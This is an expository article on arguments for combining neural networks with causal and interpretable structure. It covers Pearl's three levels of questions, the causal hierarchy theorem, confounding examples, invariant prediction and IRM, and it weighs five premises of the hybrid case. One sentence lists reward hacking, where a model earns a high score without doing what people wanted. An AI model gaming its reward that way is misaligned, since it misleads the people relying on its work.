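# Combining deep learning with causal and interpretable models

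## The argument for a hybrid approach and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits neural networks with many layers to large amounts of data. Nearly all of today's best systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and producing text use it. Since the mid-2010s, a loose group of computer scientists, statisticians and psychologists has argued that even accurate networks lack a representation of what causes what and a form that people can read. They propose combining networks with explicit structure that has one or both. Other researchers reply that a large enough network learns the structure it needs from its data, and that people can extract it afterwards.

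### What a network learns

A neural network consists of simple processing units in layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the pixels of a photograph, the middle layers transform them, and the last layer gives an answer, such as "dog". Each connection between units has a numerical strength, which is random before training. Engineers show the network an example whose answer they know, measure the error in its output, calculate which small change to each connection would have reduced that error, and make all those changes at once. They repeat this over the whole data set, often many times, until the average error on the training examples is low. This is standard training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Engineers first train a large language model the same way, using the text so far as the input and the next word as the answer.

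Training a network produces a function, a rule for turning inputs into outputs that fits the examples. The function approximates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given an observed X. Training rewards correct answers regardless of the reasons behind them. If open umbrellas appear with rain in the data, the network will use umbrellas to predict rain, and it will usually be correct.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses umbrellas to show what deep learning is missing, and the example also illustrates most of the basic terms. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects. Here, arrows run from rain to open umbrellas and to wet pavements. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other, as rain does with umbrellas and wet pavements. An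 intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. Making everyone in the street close their umbrellas is an intervention, and it does not stop the rain, although seeing closed umbrellas is good evidence that the rain has stopped. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in, such as when an umbrella-based rain detector from London is used in a city where people carry umbrellas against the sun. A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and random noise.

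An interpretable model is one whose whole computation a person can read and follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that an algorithm found in arrest data from Florida. The complete model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. A hybrid system joins a trained neural network to an explicit structure, such as a causal graph, a set of rules, a simulator or a readable formula. For example, Marcus (2020) notes in *The Next Decade in AI* that Google Search combines neural networks with the Knowledge Graph, which stores facts as explicit links between named things.

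### The five premises

The case for hybrids rarely appears whole in one place. Assembled from its various advocates, it runs like this:

1. A model trained only to predict from observations cannot in general say what an action would do.
2. Such a model leans on regularities that break when conditions change, while causal relations hold.
3. People cannot properly check or correct a system whose reasoning they cannot read.
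4. Joining explicit structure to a network supplies what is missing, at an acceptable cost.
5. More data and larger networks will not supply it by themselves.

Premises 1 to 3 are criticisms, and someone could accept all three without wanting a hybrid. Premise 4 fails if the structure that experts write down is wrong or takes too much work to write down, and premise 5 fails if a network with enough data learns the structure without help.

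The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is mathematical and has been proved under stated conditions. Premise 2 is partly mathematical, but it also depends on which relations in real data still hold in a different hospital or country. Premise 3 is about people and institutions as much as machines. Premises 4 and 5 are predictions about engineering, and the evidence for such predictions goes out of date.

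### How the case took shape

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017), an influential early statement from cognitive science, contrasted two ideas of learning. The first is pattern recognition, which means finding the features that examples with the same label share. The second is building models of the world, which a person then uses to explain what happened, imagine alternatives, and plan. Lake and colleagues thought people mostly learn in the second way. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid, and this lets them learn new things from very little experience. The paper therefore called for machines that "build causal models of the world that support explanation and understanding". It allowed that future neural networks might have such abilities built in or might learn them from related tasks. It did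 not argue for premise 5.

Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, gave a more practical reason in an early article that called for combining deep learning with causal and interpretable graphical models. A scientist who knows that X causes Y can write that into the model instead of having the model learn it from data. He conceded that a plain network will generally do better when labelled data are plentiful, but the written-in knowledge may help when data are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task. This is premise 4 with a condition that later statements tend to omit. He also expected that completely new ideas would be needed.

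Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, put the contrast more clearly, as one between functions and models. If a device blows air into a balloon and the balloon pushes up a lever, an engineer can repeatedly record the amount of air and the height of the lever, then fit a function to the pairs. The function predicts the lever's height, but it leaves out the balloon, so it can't explain why the lever does not rise in proportion to the air or what would happen if somebody pinched the balloon. Darwiche then applied this distinction to accountability, which makes premises 1 and 3 nearly the same complaint in his argument. If a self-driving car kills someone, or a face-recognition system leads to a wrongful arrest, courts will ask why, and he held that models, unlike functions, can be used to answer such questions.

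He also acknowledged the case for the other side. In his view, the surprise of the 2010s was that many tasks everyone had assumed to need reasoning needed only a well-fitted function. Nobody knew how many more tasks were like that, and he did not rule out that somebody might one day learn a function for playing Go at a high level purely from data.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causal graphs, argued less tentatively in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". He used "model-blind" to mean learning without a causal model. He sorted questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. A question about doing might ask what would happen to sales if a shop doubled its price. The shop's records cannot in general settle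 this, because any earlier price rises came about in particular market conditions, and customers may respond differently to a rise imposed from outside. Pearl held that passive observation cannot answer such questions "regardless of how big the data". He also argued that coping with distribution shift, where conditions change, requires a causal model, because one cannot tell from associations alone which mechanism has changed.

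He borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers predicted events in the sky more accurately than their Greek rivals, using methods that amounted to curve-fitting. The Greeks made wild physical models of the heavens, with tubes of fire and a hemispherical earth on the backs of turtles. On this account, that habit of modelling led Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the earth.

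The theorem behind "regardless of how big the data" proves premise 5 only for data that consist of passive observations. In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, Pearl's co-author Dana Mackenzie asked him whether AI programs still worked only at the first level, as the two had written in 2018. Pearl answered that this had changed and that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". Text can contain reports of experiments and people's own accounts of what causes what, so a program that learns from text may take in causal information that a table of sales figures does not contain. The theorem is still valid, but it does not prove that language models must fail at causal questions, so for those models premise 5 has to rest on evidence.

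The demand for readable systems has a separate history, and its best-known statement is Rudin's, about decisions on bail, parole and medical treatment. On the Florida data, the short rule list above was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. Readability did not reduce accuracy in this case, which matters for the "acceptable cost" in premise 4. Rudin also describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which marked the type of X-ray machine and was unrelated to what was in the patient's chest. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but adds that a separate explanation of the opaque network would have done so too, which helps her opponents more than it helps her. Her own remedy is mostly to replace opaque models with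 readable ones wherever the readable ones do as well. Advocates of hybrids accept her account of the problem but keep the network.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, brought in the older tradition of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. He wanted what he called robust AI, meaning systems that people can rely on to apply what they know in new situations. In one of his examples, a basic network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from even ones only, such as 0010 and 1010. It copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111, it typically answers 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person would see that the rule is to copy every digit. A computer program that copies a variable works for all values, including new ones, and Marcus wanted to bring this ability back. He granted that engineers could patch this particular failure in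 many ways, but he was worried about the general pattern.

Marcus's other evidence came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it output seventeen as the number of frogs. This is now weak support for premise 5, because later, larger language models do such sums easily. Marcus also responded to a more general argument from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that methods that exploit more computation always end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed-ended tasks, while everyday common sense is open-ended. How well that distinction has held up is open to question.

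Schölkopf and colleagues then connected premises 1 and 2. The guarantees of statistical learning theory hold when the training examples and the later cases come from the same conditions. An intervention and a move to another hospital both change those conditions, so they pose the same kind of problem for a model that has learned only correlations. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not change the birth rate.

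They also include a table of what each kind of model can do, from the differential equations of physics to a purely statistical fit. The statistical model predicts well while conditions stay the same, but it can't predict the effects of interventions, answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, or provide physical insight. However, it is the only one marked "yes" for whether it can be learned from data. The causal and physical models get a question mark. This is the weak point of premise 4, because somebody has to supply the causal graph or find a way to learn it, while a network that fits correlations doesn't need one.

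### The case in 2026

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, an AAAI conference paper, Belle and Marcus (2026) restate the argument for combining neural networks with symbols and logic. They list six limits of pure networks: weak structured reasoning, a need for large amounts of data, no easy way to add expert knowledge, opacity, no guarantee that outputs respect hard constraints, and poor performance when conditions drift. They then argue largely by elimination, saying that unless one believes scaling is enough, it is hard to see what else could deal rigorously with expert knowledge and correctness. Their argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 5, and their evidence on how language models reason comes from studies from 2022 to 2025, which tested models much weaker than those of late 2026.

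They are more careful about premise 4 than the title suggests. A network may not obey the rules that engineers wrote into its training objective, and it can learn concepts other than the intended ones. They think hybrids are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

Much also depends on how broadly "hybrid" is defined, and people on the two sides often cite the same systems. Belle and Marcus count a chatbot that calls a code interpreter as a neuro-symbolic system, though they note that this is debatable. By that definition, many of the leading commercial products are already hybrids, and their progress is evidence for the hybrid approach. If the explicit structure must represent the problem itself, the same progress seems to favor large networks that have learned to use tools.

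Two papers from May 2026 make the causal part of the case for a hybrid approach. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, by the statistician Ernest Fokoué (2026), is the more skeptical of the two that scale will help. Fokoué argues that three well-known failures have the same cause: hallucination (confident false statements by language models), reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what people wanted) and breakdown under distribution shift. In each case, he says, training has rewarded an association whether or not it reflects a mechanism. For example, if a surname often appears with a certain attribute in the training text, a language model will attach that attribute to the next person with that name. He argues that larger models and more data will not help because they don't change the training objective.

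His central result is a three-part theorem about spurious features, meaning those whose link to the outcome varies between environments. A predictor that uses them will do badly in some environment, a predictor that uses only the causal features does equally well in every environment, and standard training on a single environment will use the spurious features whenever they help there. In one of his simulations, a program must classify objects whose shape is a fairly reliable guide to the right answer and whose colour matches it 98% of the time in training. The colours are reversed in the test. The program with standard training scores close to 99% in training and 14% in the test, while one that uses only shape scores about 85% in both.

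Fokoué's paper makes premise 2 precise, but it does not test premise 5 and offers little evidence about scale. The theorem assumes that the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed while everything else changes, and it counts any feature with a stable link to the outcome as causal, so its conclusion follows partly from its definitions. Its third part concerns training on a single environment, whereas the hope for very large data sets is that they mix enough environments to expose unreliable cues. The simulations vary the amount of data and the strength of the false cue, but not the size of a network, and they include no language model. In the shape-and-colour test, the choice of which feature to trust is built into the successful program. Fokoué also maintains that language models are provably confined to the level of association because they learn from observational data, a position Pearl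 gave up for text in 2023.

The other paper of that month, *Position*, is less critical of neural networks. This ICML paper by Binkyte, Sheth, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) starts from the familiar complaint that the aims of trustworthy AI conflict, and it recasts each aim as a requirement that something stay the same under some change. For fairness, predictions should not move when a person's protected attribute changes. For robustness, performance should hold up when the model is used in a different hospital. For privacy, it should make almost no difference whether one person's record was in the training data. An explainable model should respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. Conflicts arise when a method imposes one of these requirements in every case.

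Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Age affects the outcome partly through laboratory results, which a doctor may legitimately use, and partly through insurance type, which they treat as an unfair proxy for age. A fairness method without a causal graph weakens both routes and loses accuracy. With the graph, an engineer can block only the insurance route. In a simulation of 6,000 cases, the model that used the full graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. However, a method without the full graph beat it on a hospital held out of the training data. That method trained on many varied environments and on altered copies of the data, and needed to know only which variables were sensitive.

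Binkyte and colleagues rightly describe their single simulation, which uses a graph they wrote themselves, as a proof of concept. Their wider view only partly supports the hybrid position, and a supporter of scaling could agree with a fair amount of it. They argue that causal reasoning becomes necessary once a system must meet several aims together, and that purely statistical methods can be enough for a single aim. But they consider it impractical to write down a complete causal graph for a large general-purpose model. They expect causal assumptions to enter such models mainly through the choice of data and training objectives, with explicit graphs for particular parts.

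### Causal and interpretable are separate demands

Much of this literature treats "causal" and "interpretable" as the same property. Binkyte and colleagues call causal models inherently explainable. But a model can easily have one property without the other, and another of Fokoué's simulations happens to show both cases. He generated data in which a treatment has a true effect of 0.5 on an outcome and a confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. An ordinary regression is about as readable as a model can be, but its estimate of the causal effect was off by about 0.31, whether it had 100 data points or 1,600.

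A second method, double machine learning, estimated the effect to within 0.002 of its true value. It predicts the treatment and the outcome from the confounder, then relates the parts of each that those predictions leave unexplained. The simulation used polynomials for the predictions, but any sufficiently accurate method would work, including deep networks. The estimated effect would be right even if nobody could understand the networks. Similarly, a structural causal model with hundreds of variables and a neural network for each equation would still be unreadable even if all its arrows were correct.

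Rudin's rule list for arrests is an example of a model that is readable but not causal. A judge can see exactly why it flagged someone, but can't use it to work out whether a job, a treatment programme or a sealed criminal record would change that person's chance of arrest, because it was built only to predict arrests. Rudin herself distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works.

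So a hybrid can meet one demand without helping to meet the other. Adding rules on top of a network may let people check its reasoning (premise 3) without making its predictions about actions more trustworthy (premise 1), and a causal estimator built from networks may do the reverse. Belle and Marcus concede in a footnote that combining symbols with networks does not directly address causality, though symbols that express causal knowledge might.

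## Why prediction alone does not tell what an action will do

Premise 1 is that a model trained only to predict from observations cannot in general predict what an action would do. It rests on a mathematical theorem that people often cite as proving more than it does. Once the three levels of question are defined exactly, very small examples are enough to show the problem.

### Three levels of question

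Pearl's levels of seeing, doing and imagining each have a standard notation:

- **Seeing:** P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of y among the cases where X happens to equal x.
- **Doing:** P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y if somebody sets X to x.
- **Imagining:** P(Yₓ = y | X = x′, Y = y′) is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Such questions are called counterfactual.

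Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a medical example of each: what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

A structural causal model gives all three questions an exact meaning. It has the variables of interest, their equations, a set U of background variables, and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. The values of the background variables come from outside the model and supply the noise.

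Anyone who has the whole model can answer questions about seeing, doing, and imagining. For seeing, they draw background values from P(U), run every equation, repeat this many times, and count how often Y equals y among the runs where X equals x. For doing, they first replace the equation for X with the constant x and leave the other equations unchanged. For imagining, they keep only the background values that fit what actually happened, then rerun the altered equations with those values. Answering questions at one level is difficult for someone who has only the answers from a lower level.

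### Two lamps

Suppose that each of two lamps, X and Y, is either on (1) or off (0), and that U is a fair coin.

- **Model A:** X = U and Y = U. One hidden switch controls both lamps.
- **Model B:** X = U and Y = X. The switch controls only lamp X, and a light sensor next to lamp X turns on lamp Y.

In both models, the lamps are on together half the time and off together the other half, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. A network trained on a year of records will predict lamp Y perfectly from lamp X in either model. But if somebody turns on lamp X by hand, the sensor in model B turns on lamp Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1. In model A, lamp Y still depends on the coin, so the probability is 0.5. Another year of records would not show which model is correct, because both models produce the same records.

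### A treatment that looks harmful

In the lamp example, the observations do not determine the effect. In other cases, observations can suggest an effect in the wrong direction. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
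| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated patients, 50% against 70%. These figures are correct for prediction, and an insurer who knew only whether a patient had received the treatment should use them. But the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both mild and severe cases. It looks harmful because severity is a confounder: doctors mostly give the treatment to severely ill patients, who were already less likely to recover.

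The adjustment formula corrects for this. With Z for severity, it is:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

We average the recovery rates in the severity groups, weighting each by the group's share of all patients. This gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 65% with treatment and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 55% without it. The raw comparison averages the same rates but weights them by each group's share of treated patients, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 50% with treatment.

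The formula is valid only if Z meets what Bareinboim and colleagues call the back-door criterion. The treatment must not affect Z, and Z must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, such as treatment ← severity → recovery. Whether these conditions hold depends on the causal graph, which the table does not contain.

The same numbers could also arise if doctors assigned the treatment by tossing a coin and "severe" described a patient's state a week later. In this case, the treatment raises the share of patients who become severely ill from 20% to 80%. The raw comparison is then the right one. The treatment cuts recovery from 70% to 50%, and adjusting for severity would make a harmful treatment look good. Giving severity to a network as an extra input would not show which process produced the data. The network would learn the four recovery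 rates, but somebody would still have to know how to weight them.

The error can also go the other way and make a harmful policy look beneficial. In a model that Bareinboim and colleagues built, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. A health official who relied on these figures might make everybody take the drug, but then only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The doctors in the model give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are naturally resistant to the disease. They are choosing well, because resistant patients are the ones the drug helps.

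### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are normal. For a given structural causal model, one level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that gives the same answers to all questions at the lower level also gives the same answers to all questions at the higher level. If doing collapsed to seeing, correlations alone would settle the effect of every action. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse.

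In the technical sense used here, "almost never" means that the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has exactly zero probability of having a collapse. Models with a collapse do exist, just as 0.5 exists between 0 and 1 even though a uniform random draw from that range has zero probability of picking it.

The result is stronger for the step from seeing to doing, because observations alone never determine the effects of every action. If one observed variable affects another in the true model, we can build a rival model in which a single hidden variable drives everything, as in model A. The rival produces the same observations, but none of its observed variables affects another. If the true model has no such effect, we can add one without changing the observations.

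Only the step from doing to imagining has exceptions. One is model B, where lamp Y always copies lamp X, so experiments settle every counterfactual as well. Experiments usually do not. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or there might be two equally common types of patient, one that the drug saves and one that it kills. A court might have to decide whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. The answer is no in the first case and yes in the second, but the trial results are the same in both.

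The theorem shows that some questions at the higher level stay open, but not necessarily all. It assumes nothing about how the data arose, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading it as a general impossibility result. Given the correct causal graph and no hidden confounders, one can compute the effect of every intervention from passive data, but with a hidden confounder, even the correct graph may not be enough. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph and the same observations. Setting X = 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 62.5% in one model and 25% in the other.

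Under some assumptions, passive data can reveal the causal graph itself. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) mentions a known case in which passive data determine the whole model if there are no hidden confounders, every equation is linear and the noise is not normally distributed. But the paper's theorem implies that assumptions strong enough to support causal conclusions are "statistically unverifiable in principle". Pearl makes a related point in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), saying that people can refute a causal model but can never prove one correct. The need for assumptions does not depend on Pearl's notation. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares three frameworks and starts from the same requirement.

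### Larger and more flexible networks

A structural causal model is a collection of functions plus noise, and a large enough neural network can approximate any function to any precision. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that networks can therefore represent such a model, including the effects of actions in it. It also showed that training networks to match observational data, however much there is, does not generally guarantee that they will predict those effects correctly.

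They defined a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which every equation is a neural network and the background noise is uniform between 0 and 1. They then proved that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values and whose arrows form no loops, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. But the hierarchy theorem applies to neural causal models too. Almost always, some of those that fit the observations perfectly predict different results for the same intervention, so improving the fit does not help choose between them. In the lamp example, networks can represent both model A and model B, and training may produce either.

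The obstacle is therefore missing information, not a weakness of neural networks. Xia and colleagues supply this information as a causal graph. Each network models one variable and receives only that variable's direct causes in the graph as inputs, and two networks share noise only where the graph has a hidden confounder. An effect is identifiable with these constrained networks exactly when Pearl's symbolic rules can identify it from the graph and the observations.

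This gives a practical test, in which researchers train two copies of the constrained model to fit the data while pushing the estimated effect as high as possible in one and as low as possible in the other. If the two estimates meet, the data and the graph determine the effect; otherwise, determining it requires further assumptions or an experiment. Xia and colleagues tried this on eight small graphs. The gap between the estimates shrank towards zero on the four where the effect is identifiable and stayed wide on the other four.

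They also trained an ordinary generative model on the four identifiable cases and used its P(Y | X) as an estimate of P(Y | do(X)). With more data, the model matched the observations more closely, but its estimate of the effect stayed wrong in three of the four cases. In the fourth, P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)).

### The objection from text

The theorem is about passive records, but text can contain more than that, as Pearl conceded to Mackenzie. If an electrician writes "I switched on lamp X by hand and lamp Y stayed dark", any reader can use that sentence to rule out model B. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data need not be observational, because the results in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone reads the paper instead of running the experiment. *Active Causal Experimentalist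 (ACE)* (2026) adds that textbooks contain many claims about interventions, for example that holding one variable fixed removes a false correlation between two others.

This objection succeeds against the strong form of premise 1. Fokoué anticipates it by arguing that any causal reasoning by a language model must come from "regularities in its training data rather than from genuine causal understanding". But if those regularities include the results of experiments, the theorem no longer rules out correct answers about actions, whether or not we call that understanding.

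Written explanations may also help by supplying information that rewards leave out. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on data in which the object that earned a reward always differed from the others in shape, colour and texture at once, so the rewards could not reveal which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict short written explanations that mentioned one feature. When a later test separated the features, these agents chose by whichever feature their explanations had mentioned.

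The objection has three good replies, though none restores the theorem. One is that knowledge from text is second-hand. It covers what people have investigated and written down, including their errors, and covers less about a new drug or one particular factory. Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT eventually gave an "A+ answer" to his puzzle about a firing squad, but he expected it to need fresh prompting for a problem about inoculation with the same causal structure. He was judging the models of 2023, and tests are needed to show how far today's models generalise.

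Another reply, from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), is that causal assumptions are insufficient without the right observational probabilities, and vice versa. In the hospital example, a model may have learned from text that severity confounds the effect of treatment. If it also overestimates the share of severe cases at 90%, when the true share is 50%, it will put recovery under treatment at 45% instead of 65%.

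Finally, a model may not learn from interventional data even when it has them. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes an experiment in artificial worlds where, as in the hospital, the correlation has the opposite sign to the true effect. The experiment varied the share of interventional data in a language model's pretraining from none to all. Accuracy on the direction of the effect was 0.5 with none and between 0.2 and 0.4 at the five higher shares. The theorem cannot explain the poor result when all the data were interventional, so something about how the model learned must be responsible.

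### The objection from action

A system that acts can also run its own experiments. Someone in the house with the lamps could switch on lamp X by hand ten times. In model A, the chance that lamp Y would be on every time is 1 in 1,024, so ten trials would nearly settle a question that a year of watching could not. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, produces this kind of data about what actions do.

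A network can even learn to experiment from passive training. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a network learned to imitate an expert who faced a new causal graph of five variables in each round. The expert changed each variable in turn, then chose the best action for raising a target variable. In the training rounds, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test rounds, D was the main influence on E. The network discovered the new link by running its own experiments, which it had to do because watching was not enough, and earned close to the best possible reward. It matched the expert's choices better than simple rules based on correlations did. The graphs were small and the training data showed an expert experimenting, so the result shows only that such learning is possible. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to work better.

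Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He told Mackenzie that a program that has tried two chess moves many times can predict how they turn out, but can infer nothing about a third, untried move or about the effect of doing two things together. This overstates the limits of chess programs, which routinely evaluate new moves by their similarity to familiar ones. But Pearl is right that such inferences are not guaranteed to be correct. For example, two drugs that each help on their own may be dangerous in combination, and separate trials of each drug do not rule that out.

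There are also many actions nobody can try out freely, such as exposing people to a suspected poison. A system must then learn from records of what other people did, where confounding is again a problem. The forum post *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that data on people's information, decisions, actions and outcomes already reveal something about causality. They do, but the hospital table also records decisions, actions and outcomes, and it misleads anyone who doesn't know that the doctors took severity into account. Data are interventional only when the action did not depend on other causes of the outcome, as when a coin flip decides who gets the treatment.

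### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 fully holds for a model that has only a passive record of some variables and makes no assumptions about how that record was produced. In general, such a model cannot determine the effect of an action, however much data it has and however large the network is. This limitation affects many systems in everyday use, such as a risk score fitted to hospital records or a sales forecast fitted to past prices, whenever someone uses their predictions to decide what to change.

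The limits of prediction alone have not been proven to apply to language models or to systems that experiment. A weaker claim does apply to them. They need causal information to answer questions about actions correctly, whether it comes from experiments, other people's reports or assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues sum this up with the old adage "no causes-in, no causes-out". Even experiments leave many counterfactual questions open.

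The weaker claim does not by itself justify hybrid systems. An explicit causal graph can supply the missing information in a form that people can inspect and dispute. But the theorem requires only that the information be present, and a network that has learned it from text or from its own experiments meets that requirement without a hand-written graph.

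## Whether causal features hold up when conditions change

According to premise 2, a model trained only to predict relies on regularities that break when conditions change, while causal relations hold. There are many examples of the first half, including the chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable". Researchers can test the second half by training one model on the causes of an outcome and another on every available feature, then comparing how they perform in a new hospital or country. In such tests on ordinary data, the model with every feature has usually performed better. The mathematics behind premise 2 is correct, so the explanation must lie in its assumptions.

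### The invariance idea

An intervention leaves most of a structural causal model's equations unchanged. If the outcome's own equation does not change, the distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes stays the same, whatever happens elsewhere in the system, a property called invariance. For example, rain wets the pavement in every city, but open umbrellas are good evidence of rain only in some.

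Economists have discussed versions of this idea since the 1940s. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it around: if causes give stable predictions, then a search for stable predictions may find the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from at least two environments, such as hospitals, years or experimental conditions. It has four steps:

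1. List every possible subset of the candidate features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a regression of the outcome on those features, and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Report only the features that appear in every remaining subset.

If each test has a 5% error rate, the probability that all reported features are true direct causes is at least 95%. This is because the set of true causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it passes, it contains every feature common to all the subsets that pass.

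Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when experimenters knocked out other genes than when they did not, so the empty subset of predictors fails the test. Once the regression included the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene is a candidate cause of the first.

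Researchers don't need to know what changed between the environments, but the method is conservative in order to keep its guarantee. With only one environment, the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causal features. The number of subsets to test doubles with each extra feature. The guarantee fails if an intervention acts on the outcome itself, or if a hidden confounder distorts the link between the outcome and its causes.

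### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction chooses among features that could plausibly be causes, such as the activity of a gene, but a pixel is not a plausible cause. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted a version for neural networks. Their example is a network that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network learns to classify the landscape and then fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

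Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show grass, and 90% of those from another. If engineers mix the pictures, as they usually do, grass looks like an excellent clue. If they keep the countries separate, they can see that the reliability of grass varies, while a cow's shape is equally informative in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this difference. It aims to learn a representation of the image for which the same classifier works best in every environment, in this case each country. It does not aim to recover causal variables from the image, which is a separate research problem.

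To state this exactly, split the network into a part Φ that turns the input into a representation and a final classifier w that turns the representation into an answer. Write Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for the average error in environment e. IRM's objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

This is standard training with an added constraint. The constraint rules out a representation that records grass, because the best weight to put on grass differs between the two countries.

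The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero in every environment, no rescaling would reduce the error in any of them. λ determines how much accuracy the engineer will give up to bring the gradients closer to zero.

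A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what the constraint excludes. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. The regression on both variables is more accurate until someone intervenes on X₂. If X₂ is set to a million, every predictor that gives it any weight will fail badly.

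Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds predictors that stay invariant in new environments, but only for linear models trained on enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which include deep networks.

### The coloured-digits test

Their main experiment, now a standard test, uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it predicts the label better than the shape does. In the test environment, the colour matches only 10% of the time.

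| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Standard training did far worse than guessing because it relied on colour. IRM recovered most of the lost accuracy without anyone specifying which clue to ignore, but removing the colour worked even better.

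Later work found that IRMv1 does not reliably pick out whichever clue is stable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) included variants in which colour was the stable clue and the digit was not, and IRMv1 failed most clearly on these.

### How large a shift has to be

The coloured-digits test does not merely weaken the false clue. It reverses it, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters.

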